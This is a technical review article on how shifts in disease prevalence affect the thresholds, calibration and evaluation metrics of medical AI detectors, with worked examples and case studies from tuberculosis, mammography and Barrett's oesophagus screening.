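Among 10,000 people, of whom 100 are ill, a detector using the validation-set threshold of 1.69 finds 62 of the ill and raises 448 false alarms. Its accuracy is 95.1%, while calling everyone healthy would be 99% accurate, so a developer who went by accuracy would prefer no detector. Accuracy is a poor target for screening because it counts both kinds of error equally, whereas people accept screening because they think missing a cancer is much worse than calling back a healthy person. Flores and colleagues add that comparing accuracy between samples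 with different prevalences is generally not meaningful.

Youden's index is highest where the likelihood ratio is 1, so the threshold it gives does not change with prevalence. Under the cost formula, using that threshold means counting a missed case as (1 − π)/π false alarms, which is 4 at a prevalence of 20% and 99 at 1%.

*A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) used Youden's index to choose a threshold for Mirai, an open-source model that estimates breast cancer risk, on 114,229 screening mammograms, 0.76% of them from women with cancer. The threshold had a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 75%, and 97.8% of the mammograms above it showed no cancer. The study was about ruling mammograms out, so a radiologist would still read every mammogram above the threshold, and only those below it would go unread.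 That false positive rate would be far too high if the threshold were used to decide which women to call back.

This threshold, which Bernstein and colleagues call mathematically optimal, is optimal only if missing a cancer is as bad as reading about 131 healthy mammograms. They also tried a lower threshold, which would spare radiologists 36% of the readings instead of 75%. Moving from the lower threshold to the higher one saves about 44,000 readings but misses 111 more cancers that radiologists had caught. Deciding whether to accept one more missed cancer for every 400 readings saved requires a value judgment.

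Developers often use F1, the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity, when disease is rare. It equals twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of the number of people flagged and the number who are ill. Flagging one more person, with risk r, adds 2r to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so F1 rises only if 2r is greater than the current F1. The best cut-off on a calibrated risk is therefore half the highest F1 that the detector can reach.

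The maximum F1 depends on the positive rate, because PPV does. In the model it is 0.71 with the validation set's 20% positives and 0.32 with the clinic's 1%, so the cut-off on the risk, which is half the maximum F1, falls from 0.35 to 0.16. The threshold on the measurement still rises, from 1.39 to 2.47, because reaching a risk of 0.16 takes much stronger evidence when the disease is rare. Maximising F1 weights a missed case as heavily as about 1.8 false alarms in the validation set and 5.2 at the clinic. This is less extreme than accuracy, which weights the two errors equally, but few screening programmes would choose either F1 ratio deliberately.

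### Validation and test sets with different positive rates

Prevalence can differ between validation and testing even before a detector reaches a clinic. In RARE25, a competition on Barrett's oesophagus, 9% of the validation images showed disease, but the organisers scored entries at a prevalence of about 1%. An entrant who chose a threshold by F1 or PPV on the validation images would have tuned it for the wrong prevalence.

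In the model, at the threshold with the highest F1 in the validation set, F1 drops from 0.71 to 0.15 when the share of positives falls from 20% to 1%. Choosing a new threshold would raise it to only 0.32, less than half the original score. Godau and colleagues also found in their imaging experiments that decision rules tuned for one class balance could do badly at another.

If the test set has the same enriched mix as the validation set, PPV and F1 will be similar in both. Developers may then not discover until the system is in use that a larger share of its alarms are false at lower prevalence.

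Developers who know the prevalence at the clinic can correct for it when they choose the threshold. Flores and colleagues weight each ill person by the clinic's prevalence divided by the proportion of ill people in the dataset, and each healthy person by the corresponding ratio for healthy people. If 20% of the dataset is ill and the clinic's prevalence is 1%, each ill person counts as 0.05 of a person and each healthy person as 1.24. Developers can then choose the threshold that gives the highest F1 or the lowest cost on the weighted counts.

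Weighting adds no information, however. In a validation set of 1,000 people, 800 of them healthy, only one or two healthy people would be expected to score above 2.90, the threshold for a PPV of 50% at the clinic. One more or one fewer would change the estimated PPV a lot.

### Thresholds set on a few dozen positives

Small numbers of ill people cause a similar problem. Suppose that developers want a sensitivity of 90% and have 30 ill people in the validation set. They choose the highest threshold that still catches 27 of them, which depends on one person's score, the fourth lowest of the 30. In 95% of repeated samples, the true sensitivity of a threshold chosen this way would lie between about 73% and 96%.

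False alarms vary even more than sensitivity. In the two-bell-curve model, those sensitivities correspond to false-positive rates of 8% and 41%. At 1% prevalence, the clinic could get between 84 and 408 false alarms per 1,000 people, even though the developers followed the same rule each time. With 150 ill people, the sensitivity range narrows to 84–94%.

Researchers who plan for this uncertainty arrive at similar numbers of cases. In *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis*, Scott, Perumal and colleagues (2025) calculated that they needed at least 138 people with tuberculosis to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) put the requirement at 150 to 200 cancers, which takes 10,000 to 15,000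 examinations. A threshold based on specificity or the call-back rate is easier to set because healthy people are plentiful, and for the call-back rate developers don't need to know who is ill.

### Tuberculosis detection from chest X-rays

Tuberculosis programmes have more experience than most with setting thresholds locally. Their software gives each chest X-ray a score, often from 0 to 100, and people who score above the threshold provide sputum for a laboratory test. The World Health Organization has recommended such software since 2021. EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), a reposted announcement, reports that WHO maintained a conditional recommendation for people aged 15 and over in its 2025 guidelines and approved six products that year.

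WHO tells programmes to calibrate the threshold for each setting and population because more than prevalence varies. In the evaluations it reviewed, the same software at the same threshold had very different sensitivity and specificity in different places. The Stop TB Partnership, an international group that supports tuberculosis programmes, also warns in its slides that no single threshold gives the same results across products, software versions and uses.

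Scott and colleagues tested version 7 of a product called CAD4TB on X-rays from community screening in South Africa, using 501 people with tuberculosis and 938 without. To reach 90% sensitivity, they had to lower the threshold from the developer's setting of 50 to 5, where specificity was only 44.9%. WHO's specificity target at the time was 70%, and WHO has since issued new targets.

Prevalence cannot explain the gap between 5 and 50. A threshold for a fixed sensitivity depends only on the scores of people who have the disease, so it did not matter that 35% of the sample had tuberculosis, compared with 2.6% of the participants in the original studies. The gap more likely arises because community screening finds people with earlier or milder disease than clinics do. The software had an AUROC of 0.79 in people without symptoms and 0.85 in people with them. It also did worse in people with HIV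 (0.76) than in people without it (0.85).

In many places, nobody has the laboratory results needed to measure sensitivity. Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, describe how a programme in Manila managed without them:

- Radiologists had sent 224 of 641 people (35%) for a sputum test before the software arrived. The team ran the software on the same X-rays and found that a threshold of about 27 would refer the same number. It started slightly lower, at 25, to miss fewer cases.
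- The laboratory could handle about 30 referrals a day from up to 87 people screened, a maximum of about 35%. In the first two weeks the software referred 33 of 88 people (37.5%), so the team raised the threshold to 28.
- Over the next eight months, people with scores of 28 to 31 had 473 sputum tests, and only 7 (1.5%) were positive. The team raised the threshold to 32, and the referral rate fell from 32.6% to 24.7%.

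The first change rested on very little evidence. With 88 people, a referral rate of 37.5% is compatible with a long-term rate from about 27% to 48%. The change to 32 was much better supported, and it resembles the cost rule. The 1.5% estimates the risk just above the old threshold, and by raising the threshold the team decided that finding one case was not worth 67 tests.

The maker's recommended threshold, which Carnimeo and colleagues give as 60, would have saved 1,579 tests but missed 88 (25.9%) of the 340 cases found among people scoring 28 or more. That is one missed case for every 18 tests saved. The true number of missed cases could be higher at every threshold, because people who scored below 28 had a sputum test only if they had symptoms or a doctor overrode the software.

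Few programmes can do much more than this, because a full calibration study needs laboratory tests for a large group of people, including those with low scores. *Computer-aided detection thresholds for digital chest radiography interpretation in tuberculosis diagnostic algorithms* (Vanobberghen, Keter and Jacobs, 2024) notes that cost and logistics often rule out such a study, and suggests using data from national tuberculosis prevalence surveys. WHO advises programmes to keep checking the share of X-rays that the software reads as abnormal, whatever method they use.

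### A second reader for British mammograms

In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram, and a further review called arbitration settles disagreements. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested what would happen if Google's software replaced the second reader. The study used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres, so it did not affect anyone's care, and 22 readers carried out new arbitrations.

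Google set a separate threshold for each centre using 10,000 earlier cases from that centre, and the researchers excluded those women from the test. Kelly and colleagues, who evaluated the same software, say the aim was the highest sensitivity the centre could tolerate in practice. If the 10,000 cases had the usual mix, they would have included about 75 cancers found at screening, or around 160 counting those found over the next three years. That is enough to set a threshold that is reasonably stable but not precise.

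| | Two human readers | Human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Specificity before arbitration | 91.3% | 88.2% |
| Specificity after arbitration | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| Call-back rate | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| PPV | 18.0% | 20.0% |
| Arbitration rate, centre 1 | 3.9% | 9.4% |
| Arbitration rate, centre 2 | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Sensitivity looks low because it includes every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, many of which nobody could have seen on the first mammogram. The two arrangements performed about equally well after arbitration, and the software halved the number of initial human readings. But the arbitrators had much more work. They correctly overruled the software for 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women it flagged, but also overruled it for 93 women who had cancer or later developed it.

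The software performed almost identically at the two centres, yet arbitrations rose by 142% at one and by 22% at the other. The first centre reviewed only disagreements, so most of the software's false alarms created a new case for review. The second already reviewed every woman whom either reader wanted to call back. A false alarm therefore creates different amounts of work at the two centres, which is a reason to give them different thresholds even if their patients and prevalence are the same. Local thresholds also need updating. When Google later ran the software on new mammograms at the same centres, it had to raise both thresholds.

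## How can scores be corrected for a new prevalence?

A threshold based on the consequences of missed cases and false positives works only if a score of 0.05 means a risk of about 5% at the clinic that uses it. Developers can often restore that meaning without retraining the detector. If they know the clinic's prevalence, they can adjust the scores directly. If they don't, they can try to estimate it from the detector's output, which is much harder when the disease is rare.

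### When the clinic's prevalence is known

Intercept-only recalibration adds the same number, b, to the log-odds of every score, as in the correction for balanced training. If a detector is calibrated on data with 20% positives and moved to a clinic with 1%, b is the log-odds of the new prevalence minus the log-odds of the old one, or −4.60 − (−1.39) = −3.21.

Developers can also find b by running the detector on the clinic's patients and adjusting b until the average corrected score equals the prevalence. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method. It makes the scores right on average even when the size of the original offset is unknown, which is common after SMOTE.

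Temperature scaling is probably the most popular way to recalibrate neural networks, but it doesn't correct for a new prevalence. It divides the log-odds of every score by a number T, the temperature. Neural networks are often overconfident, and a T above 1 pulls their scores towards 0.5. But a score of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, so it stays at 0.5 whatever T is. The table shows what happens to a detector calibrated on balanced data and then used at 1% prevalence.

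| Original score | T = 2 | T = 0.5 | Subtracting 4.60 (the true risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.9999 | 0.50 |

In the two-bell-curve model, temperature scaling would not change the scores. After balanced training, the log-odds of ill and healthy people are mirror images of each other, so the best temperature is exactly 1 at every prevalence. The average score at 1% prevalence would stay at 0.23.

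Affine scaling divides the log-odds by T and then adds b, so it can correct both overconfidence and an offset. With two classes, it is the same as Platt scaling. A clinic with enough diagnosed patients can fit T and b to them. If it has too few, developers can fit T and b to their old calibration data if they weight the two classes to match the clinic's prevalence. Without the weights, the scores would be calibrated for the balanced set instead of the clinic. Flores and colleagues weight the classes in the same way when they choose a threshold.

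### A five-step workflow for medical images

Godau and colleagues built a workflow around weighted affine scaling. The workflow needs an estimate of the clinic's prevalence but no diagnosed patients from the clinic until the last step.

1. Estimate the prevalence from medical records, epidemiological studies or the detector's output on the new images. At this point developers should also check that the disease causes what the image shows, since the method assumes that ill and healthy people each look the same as before.
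2. Recalibrate the scores by affine scaling with prevalence weights.
3. Evaluate the detector by its expected cost, which is the average cost of its errors at the clinic's prevalence.
4. For each image, choose the decision with the lowest expected cost according to the recalibrated scores. With two classes, this is the cost-based threshold C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).
5. Test the result on real data from the new clinic.

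Few researchers seem to do any of this. Godau and colleagues found 53 papers from 2020 to early 2023 that used the same datasets as their own study, and only one explicitly mentioned recalibration. About three quarters did not state how they turned scores into decisions, and the team assumes that most of these picked the class with the highest score.

The workflow was tested on the same 30 medical tasks on which calibration error had grown with class imbalance. The tasks were public, had between 1,200 and 121,583 images each, and included X-rays, MRI scans, endoscopy, microscopy and photographs of the retina. For each task, a neural network was trained, recalibrated on a validation set, and tested on a balanced development set and on deployment sets with class ratios of up to ten to one.

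The first experiment compared ways of correcting the scores. Temperature scaling was not enough, even with prevalence weights. Only affine scaling with these weights consistently kept the calibration error low, and the error stayed close to zero up to a ratio of ten to one.

The second experiment covered decisions in the 24 two-class tasks. Recalibrating the scores and picking the more probable class reduced the expected cost by 25% on average, compared with using the original scores. Missed cases and false alarms were weighted equally, so the expected cost was the error rate. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much recalibration would help in cancer screening, where a missed cancer is considered far worse than a false alarm. Picking the more probable class was not the best rule for F1 or for the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely decisions and diagnoses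 agree.

The third experiment asked whether test results on the balanced development set predicted results on the deployment set. The largest gaps were:

| Measure | Original scores | Recalibrated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| F1 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| MCC | 0.32 | 0.27 |

Recalibration made the gap in accuracy larger, and the two-bell-curve model shows how this can happen. With its original scores and a cut-off of 0.5, a detector trained on balanced data is 84% accurate both on a balanced test set and at 9% prevalence. After recalibration for 9% prevalence, it is 93% accurate there but only 71% accurate on the balanced set, because it flags far fewer people. Recalibration therefore makes the detector more accurate in the clinic but makes the old test set a worse guide to that accuracy. Expected cost calculated with the deployment prevalence did not have this problem.

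Godau and colleagues repeated the experiments with slightly wrong prevalences and got similar results. However, small errors matter more when disease is rarer, and even their most unbalanced two-class sets had about 9% positives. If the true prevalence is 1% and developers assume 2%, every corrected score implies about twice the true odds of illness.

A fuller journal version, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), again uses 30 medical tasks and addresses the first step of the workflow, estimating prevalence. It reports that developers can do this accurately and reliably from data, without extra diagnoses from the clinic.

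### Estimating prevalence from the number of alarms

Lipton and colleagues give the example of a pneumonia detector trained in August that consistently flags about 0.1% of X-rays. In January it flags 5%. Its false-positive rate can't have been much above 0.1% in August, so if healthy people's X-rays look the same in January, nearly all of the new alarms must be real. If the detector also misses 30% of pneumonia cases, the true prevalence in January is about 7%.

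Epidemiologists call the general version of this calculation the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen. The share of people whom a detector flags is

share flagged = sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for the prevalence gives

prevalence = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For example, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, applied to 10,000 people at 1% prevalence, flags 90 ill people and 495 healthy ones, or 5.85% of everyone. Subtracting the 5% false-positive rate leaves 0.85%. Dividing that by 0.85, the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, gives the correct prevalence of 1%.

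The confusion-matrix method of Lipton and colleagues extends this to any number of classes. It has three steps:

- On labelled data from the original setting, count how often the detector makes each combination of prediction and true class, such as "predicted pneumonia, actually healthy". The table of these shares is the confusion matrix, C.
- Run the detector on unlabelled data from the new setting and record the share of each prediction, μ.
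- Solve the equations Cw = μ. Each entry of w is a class's new share divided by its old share, so multiplying by the old shares gives the new ones.

With two classes, this method gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate. Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true value as both datasets grow, provided that cases within each class look the same as before, every class in the new setting also occurred in the old one, and the equations have a single solution. For two classes, the solution is unique if the detector flags ill and healthy people at different rates. The scores don't have to be calibrated, because the method measures the detector's errors directly.

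### Why the estimate is fragile for rare disease

At low prevalence, the Rogan–Gladen estimator subtracts one small number from another of nearly the same size. In the example, 5 of the 5.85 percentage points are false alarms. Suppose developers assume a specificity of 95%, but the real figure at the clinic is one point higher or lower:

| Real specificity | People flagged per 10,000 at 1% prevalence | Estimated prevalence (true value 1%) | Estimated prevalence (true value 20%) |
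|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 684 | 2.2% | 20.9% |
| 95% | 585 | 1.0% | 20.0% |
| 96% | 486 | −0.2% | 19.1% |

An error of one percentage point in specificity moves the estimated prevalence by about one point, whether the true prevalence is 20% or 1%. This hardly matters at 20%, but at 1% it can double the estimate or make it negative. An error in sensitivity is much less harmful. If the real sensitivity were 80% instead of the assumed 90%, a true prevalence of 1% would be estimated as 0.9%.

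An estimate of specificity can realistically be off by one percentage point. Even if nothing about the patients or equipment changes, measuring a specificity of 95% to within one point takes about 1,800 healthy people, and measuring it to within 0.2 points takes about 46,000.

The mistake carries over into the corrected scores. If the prevalence is estimated at 2.2% instead of 1%, a rule meant to flag people with a risk above 4.8% would flag those with a true risk above about 2.2%. In the two-bell-curve model, this would raise the false-positive rate from 3.6% to 7.9%.

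Chance also adds uncertainty to the prevalence estimate. Even with 10,000 people and a perfectly known sensitivity and specificity, its 95% range runs from about 0.5% to 1.5%. Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025) argue in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* that a method must both correct the bias from the training prevalence and quantify the remaining uncertainty. Researchers usually quantify this uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeating the estimate on resampled data, or by Bayesian methods. Igiraneza and colleagues say it is unclear which is better.

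Diagnosing a random sample of patients is often a better use of effort. To measure a prevalence of 1% with the same precision from the detector's results alone, a clinic would need about eight times as many people, even if it knew the detector's error rates exactly. A clinic that confirms or rules out the disease in everyone it flags can instead estimate prevalence by dividing the number of confirmed cases by the number of people screened and then by the sensitivity. In the example, this gives 90 / 10,000 / 0.90 = 1%. An error in the assumed specificity doesn't affect this estimate.

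### Estimating prevalence from the scores

Counting alarms ignores the difference between a score barely above the threshold and one close to 1. Expectation-maximisation (EM) uses every score in full. The method comes from Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), and it looks for the prevalence that makes the new scores most likely:

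1. Start with the prevalence for which the scores are calibrated.
2. Correct everyone's score as if the current guess were true.
3. Average the corrected scores, and use the average as the next guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Suppose a shadow appears on the X-rays of 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy ones. A detector calibrated on balanced data gives a score of 0.90 to X-rays with a shadow and 0.10 to those without. At a clinic with 1% prevalence, 10.8% of X-rays have a shadow. EM starts with a prevalence estimate of 50%, and its next estimates are 18.6%, 9.5%, 6.3% and 4.7%. After dozens more rounds, the estimate settles at 1%, where an X-ray with a shadow gets a corrected score of 0.083 and one without gets 0.001. The corrected scores then average 1%, so another round doesn't change the estimate.

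Unlike the Rogan–Gladen estimate, the EM estimate can never be negative. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, also prove that the likelihood has no local maxima below the global maximum where EM could get stuck.

EM relies on the scores being calibrated before it starts. Suppose the detector in the example were overconfident and gave scores of 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 0.90 and 0.10. EM would then treat a shadow as far stronger evidence of illness than it is, and would estimate a prevalence of 10% at the same clinic instead of 1%. The confusion-matrix method would still give 1%, because its labelled data would show that 10% of healthy people have a shadow.

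Alexandari and colleagues therefore recalibrate the scores on labelled data from the original setting before running EM. They found that temperature scaling alone could leave the scores too high or too low on average, so they added a separate offset for each class. With two classes, this is again Platt scaling. They also start EM from the average recalibrated score on the labelled data instead of the actual share of positives, because if the two differ, starting from the actual share would make EM estimate a shift even when the prevalence hasn't changed.

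Their medical test used 3,514 photographs of the retina, graded for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the blood vessels at the back of the eye. In the original data, 73% of the photographs were healthy, and the researchers simulated clinics where 50% or 90% were. They measured the squared error in the estimated ratio of new to old class shares. With 90% healthy and 1,500 photographs for recalibration, the median error was 0.057 for EM on the original scores, 0.010 for EM after recalibration with offsets, and 0.014 for the best confusion-matrix method. Recalibration also raised EM's improvement in diagnostic accuracy from 1.6 to 3.7 percentage points. The lowest disease prevalence tested was 10%, so the results do not cover prevalences as low as 1%.

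*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) explains why EM usually outperforms the confusion-matrix method. The confusion-matrix method is roughly equivalent to EM with calibration so coarse that it gives everyone with the same predicted class the same probability. This loses detail, which makes the estimate less precise. The experiments used artificial data, handwritten digits and small pictures of animals and vehicles, but no medical data.

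### Tests from 2026

According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026), EM with bias-corrected calibration was still the strongest existing method, but the paper's new method outperformed it. The new method first accepts the detector's most confident predictions and counts how often each class occurs among them. It then works through the remaining cases from most to least confident, correcting each prediction with the current counts and updating the counts with the result.

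Zhang and colleagues tested this only on handwritten digits and everyday pictures, and it could work poorly for rare diseases. If a model trained on balanced classes were used at 1% prevalence, half of its diagnoses with a score of 0.99 would be wrong, so the initial counts would be too high.

Liu, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping*, applied EM to real differences between groups of patients. They trained a model on data from 958 women to sort breast tumours into six types by gene activity, then used it on 987 women in one outside dataset and 266 in another. Doctors had labelled the tumours in both outside datasets under a standard with only five types, so Liu and colleagues first stopped the model from predicting the sixth.

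After that change, EM raised accuracy from 79.7% to 80.7% in the larger dataset and from 68.4% to 74.1% in the smaller one. The Brier score also improved, but the average F1 across tumour types fell. When run without the information that the sixth type was missing, EM estimated that it made up 7.5% of tumours. Some of those tumours might well have counted as the sixth type under the original standard. EM cannot distinguish a difference in how two hospitals define a disease from a difference in its prevalence.

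*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, October 2026) tested EM on five text-classification datasets, none of them medical. The main model, Jev, is a commercial product that picks from a list of options without training on the task. Jev's original prevalence is therefore unknown, so the researchers substituted its average prediction on a set of unlabelled examples.

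EM reduced Jev's calibration error by 2.7 percentage points on financial news and 1.8 points on hate speech, the two datasets where calibration was worst. It had no clear effect on the other three. Recalibrating on labelled examples reduced the error much further, even though those examples had the original mix of classes.

EM also cannot correct a probability of exactly zero, because zero multiplied by any correction is still zero. Jev gave the right answer a probability of zero in 0.4% to 7% of cases. Its probabilities are rounded to two decimal places, and the same rounding in a medical detector would turn every risk below 0.5% into zero.

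Iqbal and colleagues also measured how many labelled examples a classifier needs before it outperforms Jev. A standard language model trained on each task needed 100 to 250 for hate speech but 2,500 to 5,000 for requests to a home assistant. A hospital that only wants to adjust an intercept, rather than train a new model, might need fewer. At 1% prevalence, however, even 1,000 labelled patients would include only about 10 who are ill, and the 95% range for the prevalence would be about 0.5% to 1.8%.

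### Clearing patients without a doctor's review

Li and colleagues examined what happens when a hospital uses corrected scores to decide which patients don't need a doctor's review. They used conformal prediction, which gives a set of plausible labels ("healthy", "ill", both or neither) instead of a single prediction. The method uses labelled patients to set cut-offs so that the plausible labels include the true one for a chosen share of new patients, such as 90%.

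In conformal triage, the system clears a patient only if the set contains "healthy" alone. It marks the patient as urgent if the set contains "ill" alone, and a doctor reviews everyone else. Li and colleagues also count urgent cases as reviewed, since they take up a doctor's time.

The audit used past data from 123 people with lung cancer. The "ill" group was the 28 who died within two years (23%), a lower share than among the patients used for training. The researchers repeatedly divided the 123 at random, using 31 to correct the scores by intercept-only recalibration, 31 to set the conformal cut-offs and the remaining 61 for testing. They tried one model based on clinical data and another based on radiomics. The table gives averages over 200 divisions, with a 90% target.

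| | Clinical model: patients reviewed | Clinical model: deaths cleared | Radiomics model: patients reviewed | Radiomics model: deaths cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off, original scores | 100% | 0% | 48% | 41% |
| One cut-off, corrected scores | 43% | 39% | 48% | 41% |
| Separate cut-offs for each group | 96% | 2% | 98% | 2% |

Among patients who died within two years, "deaths cleared" is the share the system would have cleared without review. For the clinical model, the correction more than halved the doctors' work but would have cleared 39% of these patients. The usual conformal measure did not reveal this problem, since the sets still included the true label for 91% of patients, compared with 92% before.

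The 90% guarantee covers all patients together, so most of the errors can fall on the smaller group. If 23% of patients die, the prediction sets may leave out the true label for as many as 44% of the patients who die and still meet the target. At 1% prevalence, a system could label every ill person healthy and still be right for 99% of patients.

Separate cut-offs protect each group, but they need enough ill people in the calibration set. A 90% target requires at least nine, and the average with 31 patients was only about seven. With fewer than nine, the method includes "ill" in every prediction set and so clears nobody. At 1% prevalence, a hospital would need about 1,300 people to have a 90% chance of including at least nine who are ill.

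The numbers come from one small group of patients, and they varied widely between divisions. The correction was also rough because, with about 7 deaths among 31 patients, the 95% range for the death rate is about 10% to 41%. But the weak models are probably the bigger problem. Among patients the corrected clinical model cleared, about 15% died within two years, not far below the 23% for the whole group.

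### When other things change too

Prevalence rarely changes on its own. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) compares recalibration methods under realistic changes, using 420 models trained on eight tasks. Four of the tasks were medical: chest X-rays, photographs of the retina, mammograms and microscope images of tissue. Among these, prevalence changed only in the X-ray and retina tasks, where the equipment and the patients also changed.

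Newer methods designed for such changes were not necessarily better than simple ones. For single models, adding a small number of unrelated images (pictures of textures) to the calibration data helped most. This made the method less confident about unfamiliar images. However, improving calibration under new conditions often made it worse under the original ones. Averaging several models helped in both settings, as did starting from a large pretrained model.

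None of the methods in the comparison uses the new prevalence, so the study does not test the corrections described above. It also cannot separate the effect of prevalence from the effects of new scanners and patients. A hospital that changes its scanner could get a wrong prevalence estimate from EM or the Rogan–Gladen estimator, because both assume that any rise in scores comes from more disease.

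### What recalibration leaves unchanged

Intercept-only recalibration, temperature scaling and Platt scaling (with a positive slope) keep people's scores in the same order. AUROC depends only on this order, so it stays the same. Isotonic regression can change AUROC slightly by giving the same score to people whose scores previously differed.

The available combinations of sensitivity and false-positive rate also stay the same, because every threshold on the corrected scores matches one on the original scores. In the two-bell-curve model, a sensitivity of 90% comes with a false-positive rate of 24% however well the developers recalibrate. Correcting the scores can help a clinic choose a better threshold, but reducing false alarms at the same sensitivity requires a detector that separates ill and healthy people better.

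Patients' risk ranking can change if a health service uses a different correction at each clinic and then compares patients across clinics. Suppose two patients at different clinics each score 0.90 on a detector calibrated on balanced data. The corrected risk is 8% at the clinic with 1% prevalence and 50% at the clinic with 10% prevalence. If appointments are limited, the service should see the patient from the higher-prevalence clinic first.

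## Which test scores change with the share of positives?

Neither recalibration nor a pure change in prevalence affects a detector's AUROC, but many other published scores change with the share of positives in the test set. A detector can therefore score well on an enriched test set and poorly at the clinic's prevalence, even if its output for any given image is the same in both settings.

### Fixed scores and moving scores

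Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, divide 22 scores calculated from the counts of true and false positives and negatives into eleven that change when only the share of positives changes and eleven that don't. They checked this by lowering the share of positives from 10% to 1% while holding sensitivity at 80% and specificity at 90%, and exactly the expected eleven changed.

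The table shows the most commonly used scores for a detector from the two-bell-curve model. The detector was trained on balanced data and flags anyone whose measurement is above 1.64. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

| | 50% positives | 10% positives | 1% positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed** | | | |
| Sensitivity | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
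| Likelihood ratio of a positive result | 12.8 | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| **Moving** | | | |
| Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| PPV | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.11 |
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| AUPRC | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Brier score, after correcting the scores for each prevalence | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.008 |
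| Calibration error of the original scores | 0 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| False alarms per true case found | 0.08 | 0.7 | 7.7 |

The fixed scores measure ill and healthy people separately, or compare one group with the other, so the sizes of the groups drop out. The moving scores mix the two groups in proportion to their size. With π for the positive rate and q for the share of people flagged, three of them are

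accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity

F1 = 2 × π × sensitivity / (π + q)

MCC = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × √[π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q))]

At 1% positives, accuracy nearly equals specificity, so it rises to 0.95 in the table even though the detector still misses 36% of cases. F1 and MCC fall because fewer people are ill while the detector still flags more than 5% of everyone tested (q), mostly false alarms.

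The Brier score appears to improve as disease gets rarer, partly because the baseline score also falls. This baseline comes from giving everyone the prevalence π as their risk, without looking at the image. It equals π(1 − π), which is 0.25 at 50% positives and 0.0099 at 1%. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) describe a scaled Brier score, which is one minus the ratio of the detector's Brier score to this baseline. In the example, the scaled score drops from 0.55 at 50% positives to 0.16 at 1%. If nobody corrected the detector's scores for the lower prevalence, its unscaled Brier score would stay at 0.11 in this symmetrical model, about eleven times the baseline at 1%.

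The fixed scores don't change with the share of positives, so they are suitable for comparing results from test sets with different positive rates but can't show the false-positive burden. Balanced accuracy is 0.79 in every column, while the number of false alarms per true case found rises 99-fold. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) lists the failure to reflect predictive values among the weaknesses of balanced accuracy. A reader can calculate the PPV from the sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, but not from AUROC alone, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no clinic would use.

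### RARE25 at two positive rates

The RARE25 competition on Barrett's oesophagus shows how much the same detector's scores can change. In the organisers' April 2026 report, Jaspers and colleagues describe final entries from 11 teams in 7 countries. The hidden test set had 3,232 diseased images and 23,176 normal ones.

The organisers ranked the teams by PPV at 90% sensitivity. For each detector, they found the threshold that flagged 90% of the diseased test images, then calculated the share of flagged images that were diseased. They did this on the whole test set and on 1,000 versions resampled to a ratio of 100 to 1, each with about 232 diseased images.

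The winning team, from the German Cancer Research Center, combined 40 neural networks and achieved an AUROC of 0.920. Its PPV at 90% sensitivity was 0.320 on the whole test set, but the median was 0.035 when there were 100 negatives for each positive. No team's median reached 0.04 at that ratio.

One false-positive rate explains both of the winner's figures:

- At 90% sensitivity, the detector flagged about 2,909 of the 3,232 diseased images.
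- If these made up 32% of all alarms, there were about 9,090 alarms, of which 6,181 were false.
- Dividing 6,181 by the 23,176 normal images gives a false-positive rate of about 27%.
- With 100 diseased images and 10,000 normal ones, the same detector would raise 90 true alarms and about 2,670 false ones, a PPV of 0.033.

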